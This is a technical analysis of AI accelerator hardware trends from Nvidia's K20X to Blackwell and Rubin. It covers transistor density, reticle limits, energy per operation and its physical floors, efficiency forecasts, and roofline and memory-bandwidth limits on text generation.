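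The H100's 16-bit speed is 3.2 times the A100's, and transistor scaling explains only part of that gain. Nvidia's Hot Chips slides list 132 processor blocks for the H100 and twice the performance per clock. Wccftech lists 108 blocks for the A100 and puts the benefit of the faster clock at 30%. Multiplying the gains from more blocks (1.22), performance per clock (2) and the faster clock (1.3) gives about 3.2. The transistor count rose by 48%, so more transistors and a faster clock explain a bit over half of the gain, measured in doublings.

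Growth in transistor counts seems to explain most of the improvement in GPU performance over a longer period, leaving aside techniques specific to AI. *KHARMA* (2024), a paper on astrophysical simulation, finds that GPUs' floating-point performance doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2023, in line with their transistor counts. The performance of a single conventional core has doubled only about every eight years since 2008.

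### Density by process generation

Wccftech's figures allow a comparison of density in Nvidia's flagship chips.

| Chip | Process | Transistors | Die area | Million per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 28 nm | 7.1 billion | 551 mm² | 12.9 |
| M40 | 28 nm | 8 billion | 601 mm² | 13.3 |
| P100 | 16 nm | 15.3 billion | 610 mm² | 25.1 |
| V100 | 12 nm | 21.1 billion | 815 mm² | 25.9 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 54.2 billion | 826 mm² | 65.6 |
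| H100 | 4 nm | 80 billion | 814 mm² | 98.3 |

Transistor density doubled every 3.4 years on average between the K20X and the H100. It rose in jumps, and the H100's density was only 1.5 times the A100's.

These figures are well below the densities usually quoted for a process. A common figure for TSMC's 5-nanometre process is 171 million transistors per square millimetre. Angstronomics' *the truth of tsmc 5nm* explains that people got it by multiplying the known 7-nanometre density by TSMC's claimed improvement, and calls such assumptions incorrect. A process also has no single density. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* describes three main libraries of circuit building blocks for one 3-nanometre process, with short, medium and tall blocks that trade density against speed.

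For newer processes, the best public numbers are TSMC's own comparisons. According to AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node*, these are for a chip that is 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analog circuits. The on-chip memory is SRAM, which stores bits in small groups of transistors beside the logic.

| TSMC process | Chip density against the one before | SRAM cell | SRAM per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
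| 7 nm | – | 0.027 µm² | 25 megabits |
| 5 nm | 1.7–1.84× (logic only) | 0.021 µm² | 32 megabits |
| 3 nm (N3E) | about 1.3× | 0.021 µm² | – |
| 2 nm (N2) | over 1.15× | 0.0175 µm² | 38 megabits |
| A16 | 1.07–1.10× | – | – |

From the 7-nanometre process to the 2-nanometre process, memory became only about 1.5 times denser. James, in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, confirms that memory cells were no smaller in N3E than at 5 nanometres, though the 2-nanometre process shrank them again. The 7-nanometre memory figures are from Jones, and the memory densities for 5 and 2 nanometres are from Lammers. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* lists the later cell sizes.

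Circuits that don't shrink limit how much denser the whole chip can become. If the logic on TSMC's mixed chip became twice as dense and nothing else changed, the chip would need 75% of its former area, so its overall density would be only 1.33 times as high.

This probably affects Nvidia's GPUs less than it affects TSMC's mixed chip. The H100's 50-megabyte cache, its largest on-chip memory, would take about 13 square millimetres at the 5-nanometre density, or under 2% of the die. A real cache needs more room, but even several times that area would leave most of the die for other things. Chips designed to hold a whole model in on-chip memory are affected more.

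Logic density is also growing more slowly. TSMC scheduled N3E for mid-2023 and N2 for the second half of 2025, so the 15% density gain took more than two years. At that pace, density would take about 11 years to double. 3DTested's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* gives a still smaller gain for A16, which TSMC planned to start producing in late 2026. A16 moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, so density isn't its main purpose. TSMC planned a larger gain, 20%, for its 1.4-nanometre process.

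A denser process lowers the cost per transistor only if the price of a wafer (the disc of silicon from which chips are cut) rises more slowly than density. Jones puts TSMC's volume price for a 3-nanometre wafer below $20,000, so a 15% gain in density lowers the cost per transistor only if a 2-nanometre wafer costs less than about $23,000. Press reports gave $30,000, which would make each transistor at least 30% more expensive. Jones thinks the usual price is lower but doesn't publish an estimate, so it is unclear whether the 2-nanometre process resumes the fall in cost per transistor that ended around 2012.

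### The largest possible die

Larger dies can't make up for slower density growth, because lithography limits their size. A lithography machine projects a chip's pattern through a mask, or reticle, onto one rectangle of the wafer at a time, and that rectangle is at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. Nvidia's flagship die grew from 551 square millimetres to 815 with the V100 in 2017 and has stayed close to the limit since.

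Larger dies are also more likely to contain defects. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the full H100 design has 18,432 FP32 cores, but the versions sold have at most 16,896. Nvidia includes spare cores so that it can turn off faulty ones, and at least 8% of the cores on every H100 it sells are disabled.

The only way to put more silicon in one GPU is to join dies. Nvidia did this with the B200, and Dally said of it in Singapore, "we kind of cheated a little bit". The B200's two dies exchange data at 10 terabytes a second, and software treats them as one GPU. Nvidia had sold boards with two or more dies since 2012, but a fairly slow switch connected those dies.

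The table compares the H100 with the B200, using dense speeds. Nvidia hasn't given the area of the B200's dies, so the last column is based on a range for each die, from 814 square millimetres, the area of the H100's die, to the maximum of 858.

| | H100 | B200 | Gain per GPU | Gain per die | Gain per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 2.6× | 1.3× | 1.23–1.30× |
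| 16-bit speed, trillion/s | 990 | 2,250 | 2.3× | 1.14× | 1.08–1.14× |
| 8-bit speed, trillion/s | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2.5× | 1.25× | 1.19–1.25× |
| Speed in the shortest format, trillion/s | 2,000 (FP8) | 10,000 (FP4) | 5× | 2.5× | 2.4–2.5× |

In number formats that both chips support, the B200 is only 8–25% faster than the H100 per square millimetre. The fivefold headline gain is the product of a factor of 2 from the second die, 2 from using half as many bits per number, and 1.25 from everything else.

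A second die helps users because the two dies exchange data much faster than separate GPUs can, but the buyer pays for twice the silicon and the power to run it. Del Sozzo and colleagues count such a pair as one GPU, so the second die accounts for one of the nearly 13 doublings in 16-bit speed that they record between 2007 and 2025. They doubt that the trend will continue at the same rate, and cite multi-die GPUs as one short-term fix whose returns may soon diminish.

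### When shrinking might end

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) tried to forecast the end of miniaturisation. It modelled the FP32 speed, excluding matrix units, of 1,948 GPUs using only process size and number of cores, which together explained 95% of the variation. The model extends the trends in both until each reaches a limit.

Epoch AI's forecast has transistors reaching their minimum size first. Epoch AI was unsure what that size would be, so it used a distribution with a median of 1.5 nanometres and most values between 0.7 (slightly more than the width of a silicon atom) and 3. After that, a chip can gain cores only by using fewer transistors per core, which also has a limit. For the fastest GPUs, the median dates were 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second. Epoch AI expected FP32 speed to level off between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 trillion operations per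 second.

It is too early to test those dates directly. TSMC's 1.4-nanometre process would pass the median limit in 2028 in name only. Epoch AI knew that "process size" was a made-up quantity, but used it because it had correlated closely with real transistor dimensions. Transistor density is a better guide, and its recent growth suggests that scaling will slow gradually rather than stop suddenly. The forecast looks reasonable if it means that shrinking transistors will contribute little by 2030.

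The speed forecast looks right, but because of a change that its model leaves out. Rubin's FP32 speed is about 130 trillion operations per second, already within the predicted range. That is 65 trillion per die, compared with 67 trillion for the H100, so FP32 speed per die has been flat since 2022. It stayed flat because Nvidia shifted towards matrix arithmetic, not because of a physical limit.

The second stage of the model doesn't match Nvidia's AI chips either. In that stage, the number of transistors per core falls, but on Nvidia's chips it rose from 2.6 million on the K20X to 4.7 million on the H100.

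Epoch AI also argued that larger GPUs would hardly change the result, for two reasons. The stronger one is that a bigger GPU costs more to make, so it doesn't by itself give buyers more computing per dollar. The weaker one is Pollack's Rule, which implies that ten times the area would give only about three times the performance. But that rule is about enlarging a single core, and the B200, with two dies, is more than twice as fast as the H100.

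## Energy per operation and the limits on lowering it

Joining two dies gives a GPU twice as many circuits, but running them all takes twice the power unless each operation uses less energy. A chip's speed is its power divided by its energy per operation, so a chip already at its cooling limit can go faster only by using less energy per operation. At the K20X's energy per operation, the B200's dense FP4 speed of 10,000 trillion operations per second would take about 600 kilowatts. Horowitz (2014), in *Computing's Energy Problem*, concluded that power had replaced the number of transistors as the main limit on computing performance.

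### Energy per operation from the K20X to the B200

The table below divides power by peak speed for three chips. A specification sheet on ManualsOnline rates the K20X at 235 watts, and NVIDIA's data sheet rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. For the B200, Dally's claimed gains of 5,000 times in speed and 1,250 times in efficiency imply four times the K20X's power, or 940 watts.

| Chip | Power | Dense peak, trillion operations/s | Energy per operation | Divided by bits per number |
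|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | 235 W | 3.94 (FP32) | 60 pJ | 1.9 pJ |
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1,979 (FP8) | 0.35 pJ | 0.044 pJ |
| B200 (2024) | 940 W | 10,000 (FP4) | 0.094 pJ | 0.024 pJ |

Energy per operation fell by a factor of about 630 from the K20X to the B200. Nvidia's figure of 1,250 is twice as large because it uses the B200's sparse speed. After allowing for the B200's shorter number format, the reduction is 79-fold.

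The 940-watt figure comes from Nvidia's claim, so it can't confirm that claim. If the B200 drew 1,200 watts, the advertised efficiency gain would be about 1,000 times. Either way, efficiency accounts for most of the increase in speed. Advertised speed doubled about 12.3 times, and two of those doublings came from the fourfold rise in power. Bit-weighted speed doubled 8.3 times, so power accounts for about a quarter of the increase on that measure.

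These are best-case figures. Epoch AI warns that chip designers calculate TDP in different ways and that training typically reaches 20% to 70% of a chip's peak speed. An H100 that drew its full 700 watts while running at 35% of its peak would use 1 pJ per 8-bit operation instead of 0.35.

### Arithmetic and data movement

Horowitz's 2014 paper also contains the most widely used list of how much energy each step of a computation takes. The middle column below gives its figures, as Dally reproduced them in 2023, for a 45-nanometre process, which is older than the K20X's. The right-hand column gives Google's figures for 7 nanometres, as cited in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026). The original 7-nanometre memory figures are for 64 bits, so the table halves them.

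| Step | 45 nm | 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Add 8-bit whole numbers | 0.03 pJ | – |
| Add 32-bit whole numbers | 0.1 pJ | 0.03 pJ |
| Multiply 8-bit whole numbers | 0.2 pJ | – |
| Multiply 32-bit whole numbers | 3.1 pJ | – |
| Multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 pJ | – |
| Multiply 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 pJ | 1.31 pJ |
| Read 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 pJ | – |
| Read 32 bits from main memory | 640 pJ | 650 pJ (DDR), 125–225 pJ (HBM) |

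Reading a 32-bit number from main memory takes 173 times as much energy as multiplying it. The ratio is higher for shorter numbers. One 32-bit read delivers four 8-bit numbers, using 160 pJ for each, while multiplying 8-bit whole numbers takes 0.2 pJ, a ratio of 800.

Newer processes have cut the energy used by arithmetic more than that used by on-chip memory. A summary of Google's comparison by the chip-software company Cadence gives an average gain of 2.6 times between 45 and 7 nanometres, but only 1.3 to 2.4 times for on-chip memory. It also gives a 6.3-fold gain for main memory, which came from moving the memory closer to the processor. The table's unchanged figure is for DDR, the memory in ordinary computers, whereas AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. *RPU* (2026), a design study for an AI chip, cites 3.44 pJ per bit for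 a recent version called HBM3e. That is 110 pJ for 32 bits, or 5.8 times less than Horowitz's figure.

Moving data farther takes more energy because a longer wire has more capacitance, and the energy to change its voltage is half the capacitance times the voltage squared. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the capacitance of a wire on a chip as about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre. (CMOS is the standard technology for making digital chips.) At 0.7 volts, changing one bit therefore takes about 0.05 pJ per millimetre. Dally, writing in Communications of the ACM, gives 1.9 pJ for moving 64 bits one millimetre, or 0.03 pJ per bit. The two figures are consistent, since a wire uses energy only when its bit changes, which lowers the average per bit moved.

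Transistors have kept shrinking, but Ho and colleagues found that the capacitance of a millimetre of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. According to Dally's figures, adding two 32-bit numbers takes 0.02 pJ, and moving them one millimetre to the adder takes 95 times as much. Moving them from corner to corner of a 400-square-millimetre chip takes 77 pJ. Fetching them from main memory takes 1,300 pJ, about 64,000 times the energy of the addition.

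Even in a memory read, most of the energy goes to moving signals along wires. Dally estimates that a 64-bit read from a 256-megabyte on-chip memory takes 58 pJ, with 57.4 pJ of it spent carrying signals 15 millimetres each way. *RPU* attributes only 0.18 of HBM3e's 3.44 pJ per bit to opening the row of cells that holds the data. It estimates that a much smaller stack, with shorter wires, would need 1.45 pJ per bit but cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte.

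### How reuse makes AI chips efficient

The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that efficiency depends increasingly on keeping data close to the circuits and less on arithmetic. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that floating-point circuits use a tiny fraction of a processor's energy. Both points need some qualification for AI chips, because matrix multiplication reuses its inputs.

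A chip multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices uses each input 1,000 times. If it fetches each input from main memory only once, Horowitz's 640 pJ per fetch works out to 0.64 pJ per use. A 32-bit multiply-and-add needs two inputs, so memory adds about 1.3 pJ to roughly 4.6 pJ of arithmetic. If the chip fetched both inputs every time, memory would add 1,280 pJ.

The H100's memory can deliver 3.35 terabytes per second. At HBM3e's 3.44 pJ per bit, running it at that rate would take about 92 watts, or 13% of the chip's 700-watt power budget. Main memory therefore can't account for most of the H100's power use. The rest goes to arithmetic, instruction overhead and leakage, as well as moving data within the chip, which can still take a lot of power.

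Chips differ a lot in how much data they need to move on-chip. *TPU v4* (2023), a paper on a Google chip, suggests why Nvidia's A100 drew 30–90% more power than the TPU. Each input to the TPU's matrix unit is used 128 times, compared with four times in the A100's smaller units, so the A100 reads its on-chip memory more often. The A100 also has about 100 times as much register storage and is a larger chip, probably with longer wires. Google's engineers said they couldn't prove that these were the causes.

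Calculating a number twice can take less energy than storing it. During training, software needs each layer's intermediate results again later. Dally puts the energy for writing one such 16-bit result to external memory and reading it back at 640 pJ, against 0.16 pJ for a multiply-and-add. Recalculating a result in a layer with 256 inputs takes 256 multiply-and-adds, or 41 pJ, about one-sixteenth of the energy for storing it. Storing uses less energy only in layers with more than about 4,000 inputs.

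Lee and Bruck are much more pessimistic. They divide the energy of one memory access by the energy of one operation, get a ratio of about 1,000 for DDR memory, and expect it to reach 3,000 by 2030. They warn that this could make AI's growth plateau unless chips compute closer to the data. But the ratio leaves out data reuse, which is the main reason AI chips work as well as they do. Lee works for SK Hynix, a memory manufacturer that could benefit if more computing moved into memory.

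The evidence for computing inside memory is mixed so far. UPMEM, which makes chips for this, claimed a 20-fold gain in efficiency. In an independent evaluation cited by Lee and Bruck, UPMEM's hardware used 11–20% less energy on some database operations and 58% more on others.

### Efficiency trends and Koomey's law

Koomey's law describes the regular doubling of computations per joule. Electronic Design's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency* (2016) gives a doubling time of about 1.6 years from the mid-1940s to 2000, a ten-billion-fold gain overall. Ho and colleagues cite 1.5 years for that period and 2.7 years since. The doubling slowed as Dennard scaling was running out and voltages stopped falling.

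Epoch AI's 2023 study found that FP32 operations per joule doubled every 3.0 years for AI chips, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 3.3, and every 2.7 years for GPUs in general, which matches the rate of Koomey's law since 2000. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) covers only the leading GPUs and TPUs and reports a doubling about every two years. The most efficient chips in 16-bit matrix arithmetic were Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion operations per joule (0.48 pJ per operation), and the H100, at up to 1.4 trillion (0.71 pJ).

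The table converts each rate into a gain over 12 years, the period of Nvidia's claim.

| Trend | Doubling time | Gain in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Koomey's law before 2000 | 1.5–1.6 years | 180–260× |
| Koomey's law since 2000 | 2.7 years | 22× |
| AI chips, FP32 (Epoch AI) | 3.0 years | 16× |
| Leading AI chips (Rahman) | 2.1 years | 57× |
| K20X to B200, dense and bit-weighted | 1.9 years | 79× |
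| K20X to B200, as Nvidia counts it | 1.2 years | 1,250× |

By Nvidia's count, the energy efficiency of AI chips has improved faster than Koomey's law at its fastest, mostly because the operations counted have used fewer and fewer bits. The bit-weighted rate is close to Rahman's, and both are clearly faster than the Koomey's law rate since 2000 but slower than the rate before 2000. In FP32, AI chips haven't beaten even the post-2000 rate. The H100's ordinary cores use about 10 pJ per FP32 operation, only 5.7 times less than the K20X used ten years earlier.

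In 2023 Epoch AI inferred from its trend that energy was not yet a realistic bottleneck for larger AI systems. This is compatible with Horowitz's view, because an AI developer can buy more chips and electricity, while a chip designer is limited by how much heat can be removed from one package.

### How low the energy could go

The best-known physical limit comes from Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

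energy ≥ k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the bound is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the ln 2.) A 4-bit operation on the B200 uses about 33 million times as much energy as Landauer's bound, so the bound does not limit today's chips.

A real transistor needs more energy than Landauer's bound, because heat would constantly flip bits at random if the energy barrier were that low. In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) put the minimum for reliable switching at about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules (aJ; 1 aJ is a millionth of a picojoule). Their simulations give 30–50 aJ per switch for a state-of-the-art transistor, about 100 times that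 minimum.

An operation also takes many switches. Mamaluy and colleagues put the energy used by the logic for a digital multiply-and-add at 0.1 to 5 pJ, with 8-bit arithmetic at the bottom of the range. At 40 aJ per switch, 0.1 pJ would be enough for 2,500 switches if the wires used no energy.

Ho and colleagues estimated how far all these costs could fall on conventional chips. They treated the energy of one operation as the sum of two parts:

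energy = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

Because nobody knows the best achievable value of any of these quantities, they gave each a range.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 0.03–1 aJ |
| Switches per operation | 30–3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per millimetre | 0.02–0.2 picofarads |
| Average wire length | 12.5–190 nanometres |
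| Wires charged per operation | 30–3,000 |
| Voltage | 0.1–0.6 volts |

The minimum of 30 switches comes from a multiplier for 4-bit whole numbers, which needs about 300 transistors, and about a tenth of the transistors in a typical circuit switch on each clock tick. The maximum allows for control circuits and other overhead. Real chips have far more transistors per operation. The H100 has about 148,000 for every 16-bit operation it completes per tick.

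The voltage range is a compromise. In theory a transistor can still switch at 36 millivolts, but it would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and Ho and colleagues doubt that complex logic could work that way. Some researchers they cite found that circuits use the least energy at about 0.2 volts, below which leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. Others argued that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts.

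Leakage turned out not to matter much because the industry adopted fin-shaped transistors in the 2010s. A chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors would leak about 520 watts at the rate typical of older transistors, but only about 0.01 watts with fin-shaped ones.

With every quantity in the middle of its range (on a logarithmic scale), switching and wires each use about 0.05 femtojoules (fJ, a thousandth of a picojoule) per operation. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from the ranges many times, which gave a higher central estimate of 0.2 fJ in total, or 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Their estimate is higher because a high value for either part is enough to raise the total. The standard deviation is about a factor of five in each direction.

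### Which precision each floor assumes

The 0.2 fJ is for FP4. Ho and colleagues converted it to 3.4 fJ for 16 bits by assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. Horowitz's figures support this assumption for multiplication, where 32-bit whole numbers take 15.5 times as much energy as 8-bit ones, close to the expected 16. The energy for addition rises only about 3.3 times, so the square rule probably overstates somewhat how much more energy longer numbers take.

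Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the best systems are approaching a floor of about 100 fJ per operation and that Koomey's law is flattening as a result, but they don't say which number format the floor applies to.

| Figure | What it covers | Number format | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's bound | Erasing one bit | – | 0.000003 fJ |
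| Mamaluy and colleagues, minimum | One reliable switch | – | 0.0004 fJ |
| Mamaluy and colleagues, today | One transistor switch | – | 0.03–0.05 fJ |
| Ho and colleagues, limit | One operation, arithmetic unit only | FP4 | 0.2 fJ |
| Ho and colleagues, limit | One operation, arithmetic unit only | 16-bit | 3.4 fJ |
| Nvidia test chip | One operation | 4-bit whole numbers | 10 fJ |
| B200 | One operation, whole GPU | FP4 | 94 fJ |
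| Katti and colleagues, floor | One operation | Not stated | about 100 fJ |
| Mamaluy and colleagues, best case today | One multiply-and-add, logic only | 8-bit | 100 fJ |
| H100 | One operation, whole GPU | FP8 | 354 fJ |

If the 100 fJ floor applied to 4-bit arithmetic, the B200 would already be slightly below it. Katti and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues as one of two sources for the figure, but Ho's central estimate for FP4 is about 500 times lower. Even for 32-bit arithmetic, the square rule gives only 14 fJ. A floor near 100 fJ is not a limit on AI arithmetic, though it is more believable for a whole system working with long numbers.

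Mamaluy and colleagues also estimate that current GPUs and TPUs use 10–100 pJ per operation in total. The K20X was in that range, but the estimate looks far too high for recent AI chips. The H100 uses 0.71 pJ per 16-bit operation at its peak speed. It would reach 10 pJ only if it ran at about 7% of that speed while still drawing full power.

Running a chip at a lower voltage saves energy but slows it down. Dally reports that Nvidia's small test chip, made with a 5-nanometre process, did 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule at 0.46 volts. Half of its inputs were zeros, which also saves energy. At that voltage, the lowest in its range, the chip's clock ran at 152 megahertz, compared with 1,760 megahertz at the highest. Slides by Intel's Shekhar Borkar report that an earlier experimental Intel processor reached about five times the usual efficiency at 0.45 volts, at a far lower clock speed.

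A die the size of the H100's could hold about 5,300 copies of the test chip. At the slow setting, they would do about 1,700 trillion operations per second on 17 watts, a third as many operations as one of the B200's dies. This estimate leaves out the memory, links and control circuits needed to keep them working, but it suggests that arithmetic accounts for only a small part of the energy a B200 uses for each 4-bit operation.

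Silicon costs more than electricity, so designers don't run AI chips this slowly. Ho and colleagues compared the H100's reported 2023 price of $30,000 with about $3,000 for the electricity to run it for five years. Halving the energy would save about $1,500, which wouldn't pay for much extra silicon. Running chips slowly would make more sense if they became much cheaper or power became harder to get.

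At 16 bits, the B200 uses about 120 times as much energy per operation as Ho and colleagues' central limit. In FP4 it uses about 440 times as much, because shortening its numbers from 16 bits to 4 makes it only 4.4 times as efficient, rather than the 16 times the square rule predicts. If efficiency improves by 40% a year from 2024, chips would reach the 16-bit limit in about 2038 and the FP4 limit in about 2042. At Epoch AI's slower FP32 rate, they would take until roughly 2045 to 2050. The factor-of-five uncertainty moves the 2038 and 2042 dates by about five years either way.

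Mamaluy and colleagues cite a US Department of Energy roadmap that calls for a 100-fold gain in the efficiency of microelectronics within 10 years and a 1,000-fold gain within 20. The 10-year target would require a return to the pre-2000 pace of Koomey's law. The 20-year target is probably beyond conventional chips unless they use numbers shorter than 16 bits, since Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit at 16 bits is only 207 times the H100's efficiency. A 1,000-fold gain over the H100 would be about one standard deviation above that estimate.

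All of these estimates assume that a chip loses the energy stored in its transistors and wires each time they switch. Reversible circuits would recover some of it, but Ho and colleagues left them out, along with optical links, analog computing and computing inside memory. *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* points out that the thermodynamic minimum energy for sending a bit is zero. For example, all the digital information on Earth travels around the sun every year using practically no energy. Wires on chips use much more because of how engineers build them, so a different technology could in principle go well below Ho's limit.

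### A forecast for 2028

In an online debate about Moore's Law in late 2021, Jacob Cannell gave GPUs, TPUs and similar chips a 65% chance of doing about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of doing about 100 times as many. Cannell argued that power already limited GPU designs more than transistor counts did.

The natural baseline is the A100, Nvidia's flagship at the time. Cannell listed its power as 250 watts, which is right for the plug-in card, but the server version draws up to 400 watts and is a fairer comparison for the B200. The last column of the table below shows the maximum power Rubin could draw and still be ten times as efficient as a 400-watt A100.

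| Number formats compared | A100 | B200 | Gain | Rubin's maximum power for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit on both | 1.28 pJ | 0.42 pJ | 3.1× | 510 W |
| 8-bit on both | 0.64 pJ | 0.19 pJ | 3.4× | 1,120 W |
| 16-bit on the A100, FP4 on the newer chip | 1.28 pJ | 0.094 pJ | 13.6× | 4,490 W |

If operations on shorter numbers count, the B200 had already reached the tenfold gain in 2024. Measured against the 250-watt A100, the B200's gain falls to 8.5 times, but Rubin's would still exceed ten times if it drew less than 2,800 watts. NVIDIA also compares chips using numbers of different lengths. Its claim that the H100's tensor cores are up to six times as fast as the A100's compares 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 with 16-bit arithmetic on the A100.

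The forecast is less likely to come true if chips are compared at the same precision. For a tenfold gain at 16 bits, Rubin, which has two dies, would have to use less power than the single-die H100. Later chips could still reach tenfold, but most of Nvidia's recent gains have been in shorter number formats. At 8 bits the outcome is uncertain, since improvement of 40% a year from the B200's level would bring the total gain to about tenfold in early 2028.

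Cannell didn't specify a number format, but later split the tenfold gain into a factor of about two from manufacturing and about five from better low-precision matrix units. That split seems to allow for shorter number formats, in which case the 65% forecast has come true. The forecast would then have been right about the gain for AI users, but less informative about how much more efficient the underlying circuits would become.

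The hundredfold gain remains unlikely on any of these measures. Even comparing FP4 on Rubin with 16-bit operations on the old chip, Rubin would have to draw less than 450 watts to reach it. A chip that met the target would use 0.013 pJ per 4-bit operation, only slightly more than Nvidia's tiny test chip used when running at less than half a volt.

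## Memory, links between chips and delivered performance

A chip's arithmetic circuits often sit idle, waiting for data. An H100 generating text for one user runs at about 0.3% of its peak speed because it can do arithmetic far faster than it can read the model's weights from memory.

### The roofline rule

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does for each byte it reads from main memory. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices of 8-bit numbers takes two billion operations on two million bytes, so its intensity is 1,000. Adding two long lists of 8-bit numbers takes one operation for every two bytes, so its intensity is 0.5.

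Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read from main memory each second. Multiplying it by the intensity gives the most operations per second that the memory can supply with data. The circuits can't exceed their own peak either, so:

delivered speed ≤ the lesser of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Engineers call this the roofline rule because a graph of the limit against intensity slopes up and then goes flat, like the outline of a roof. It goes flat where intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion FP8 operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its graph goes flat at about 590 operations per byte. Arithmetic limits the speed of the matrix multiplication, which is above that point. The addition is far below it and can't use more than 0.08% of the peak.

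Other delays usually keep real programs below the roofline. Epoch AI cites 5% to 20% of peak performance for common supercomputing work. AI training does better, at 20% to 70%, because the chip processes many tokens together and uses each weight for all of them.

### Generating text for one user, and for many

A language model can process a prompt all at once, but it generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every new token, the chip reads each weight and uses it in one multiply-and-add. That is two operations for each one-byte FP8 weight, or an intensity of 2 operations per byte. This limits an H100 to 2 × 3.35 = 6.7 trillion operations per second, or 0.34% of its peak.

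A model with 70 billion parameters stored in FP8 fills 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. For each token, the chip takes 20.9 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Reading the weights therefore limits the user to 48 tokens a second, and even infinitely fast arithmetic would hardly raise that limit.

Engineers remedy this by serving many users together, which they call batching. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone's next token. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMAX AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* gives this as the reason GPUs produce the most tokens when they serve many users at once. The table counts only the weights.

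| Users | Operations per byte | Share of peak | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.34% | 48 | 48 |
| 30 | 60 | 10% | 48 | 1,400 |
| 295 | 590 | 100% | 48 | 14,100 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 100% | 14 | 14,100 |

Up to 295 users, each extra user costs nothing. Beyond that, everyone's answers slow down and the total stays the same.

To avoid reprocessing a user's whole conversation for every new token, the chip also stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a KV cache (for "keys" and "values"). Users share the weights but not their caches, so batching doesn't reduce the reading that caches require. The caches also take up memory.

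Suppose each user's cache is one gigabyte. The H100 then has room for 10 users, not 295. For every token, the chip must read the weights and all the caches, so the number of users it can serve, with everything in gigabytes, is:

users = (bandwidth / tokens per second per user) − weights

The memory left after storing the weights also limits the number. The next table applies both limits to the H100 and to the GB300, the version of the Blackwell B300 that Nvidia sells in racks of 72. The GB300 has 278 gigabytes of usable memory and reads 8 terabytes a second, according to *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. The last column is for a hypothetical GB300 with twice the memory bandwidth.

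| Tokens/s per user | Users on an H100 | Users on a GB300 | Users with twice the bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 196 | 208 |
| 40 | 10 | 130 | 208 |
| 60 | none | 63 | 196 |
| 100 | none | 10 | 90 |
| 110 | none | 2 | 75 |

At 40 tokens a second per user, the GB300 serves 13 times as many users as the H100, although its peak 8-bit performance is only 2.5 times as high and its bandwidth 2.4 times. Most of the gain comes from the memory left over after the model's weights are loaded. The value of extra bandwidth depends heavily on the speed each user wants. Doubling bandwidth increases the number of users by 6% at 30 tokens a second, but from 2 to 75 at 110 tokens a second.

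### The memory wall

Epoch AI's 2023 study found that memory capacity and bandwidth on AI chips had each doubled about every four years, while FP32 speed had doubled every 2.3 years. The plausible ranges were three to six years for capacity and three to five for bandwidth. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall. The table shows the gap for Nvidia's flagships, using each chip's peak dense speed in its shortest floating-point format. The last column again excludes caches.

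| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth, TB/s | Peak, trillion operations/s | Operations per byte at peak | Users needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | 6 GB | 0.25 | 3.94 (FP32) | 16 | 32 |
| H100 (2022) | 80 GB | 3.35 | 1,979 (FP8) | 590 | 295 |
| H200 (2023) | 141 GB | 4.8 | 1,979 (FP8) | 410 | 206 |
| GB200 (2024) | 192 GB | 8 | 10,000 (FP4) | 1,250 | 313 |
| GB300 (2025) | 288 GB | 8 | 15,000 (FP4) | 1,875 | 469 |

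The K20X could do only about 16 operations in the time it took to read one byte from memory, so a single user could have used 3% of its peak performance. The H100 can do 37 times as many operations per byte read. Weights now take up a quarter as many bytes, which offsets part of that increase, so the share of peak performance that one user can reach fell about ninefold.

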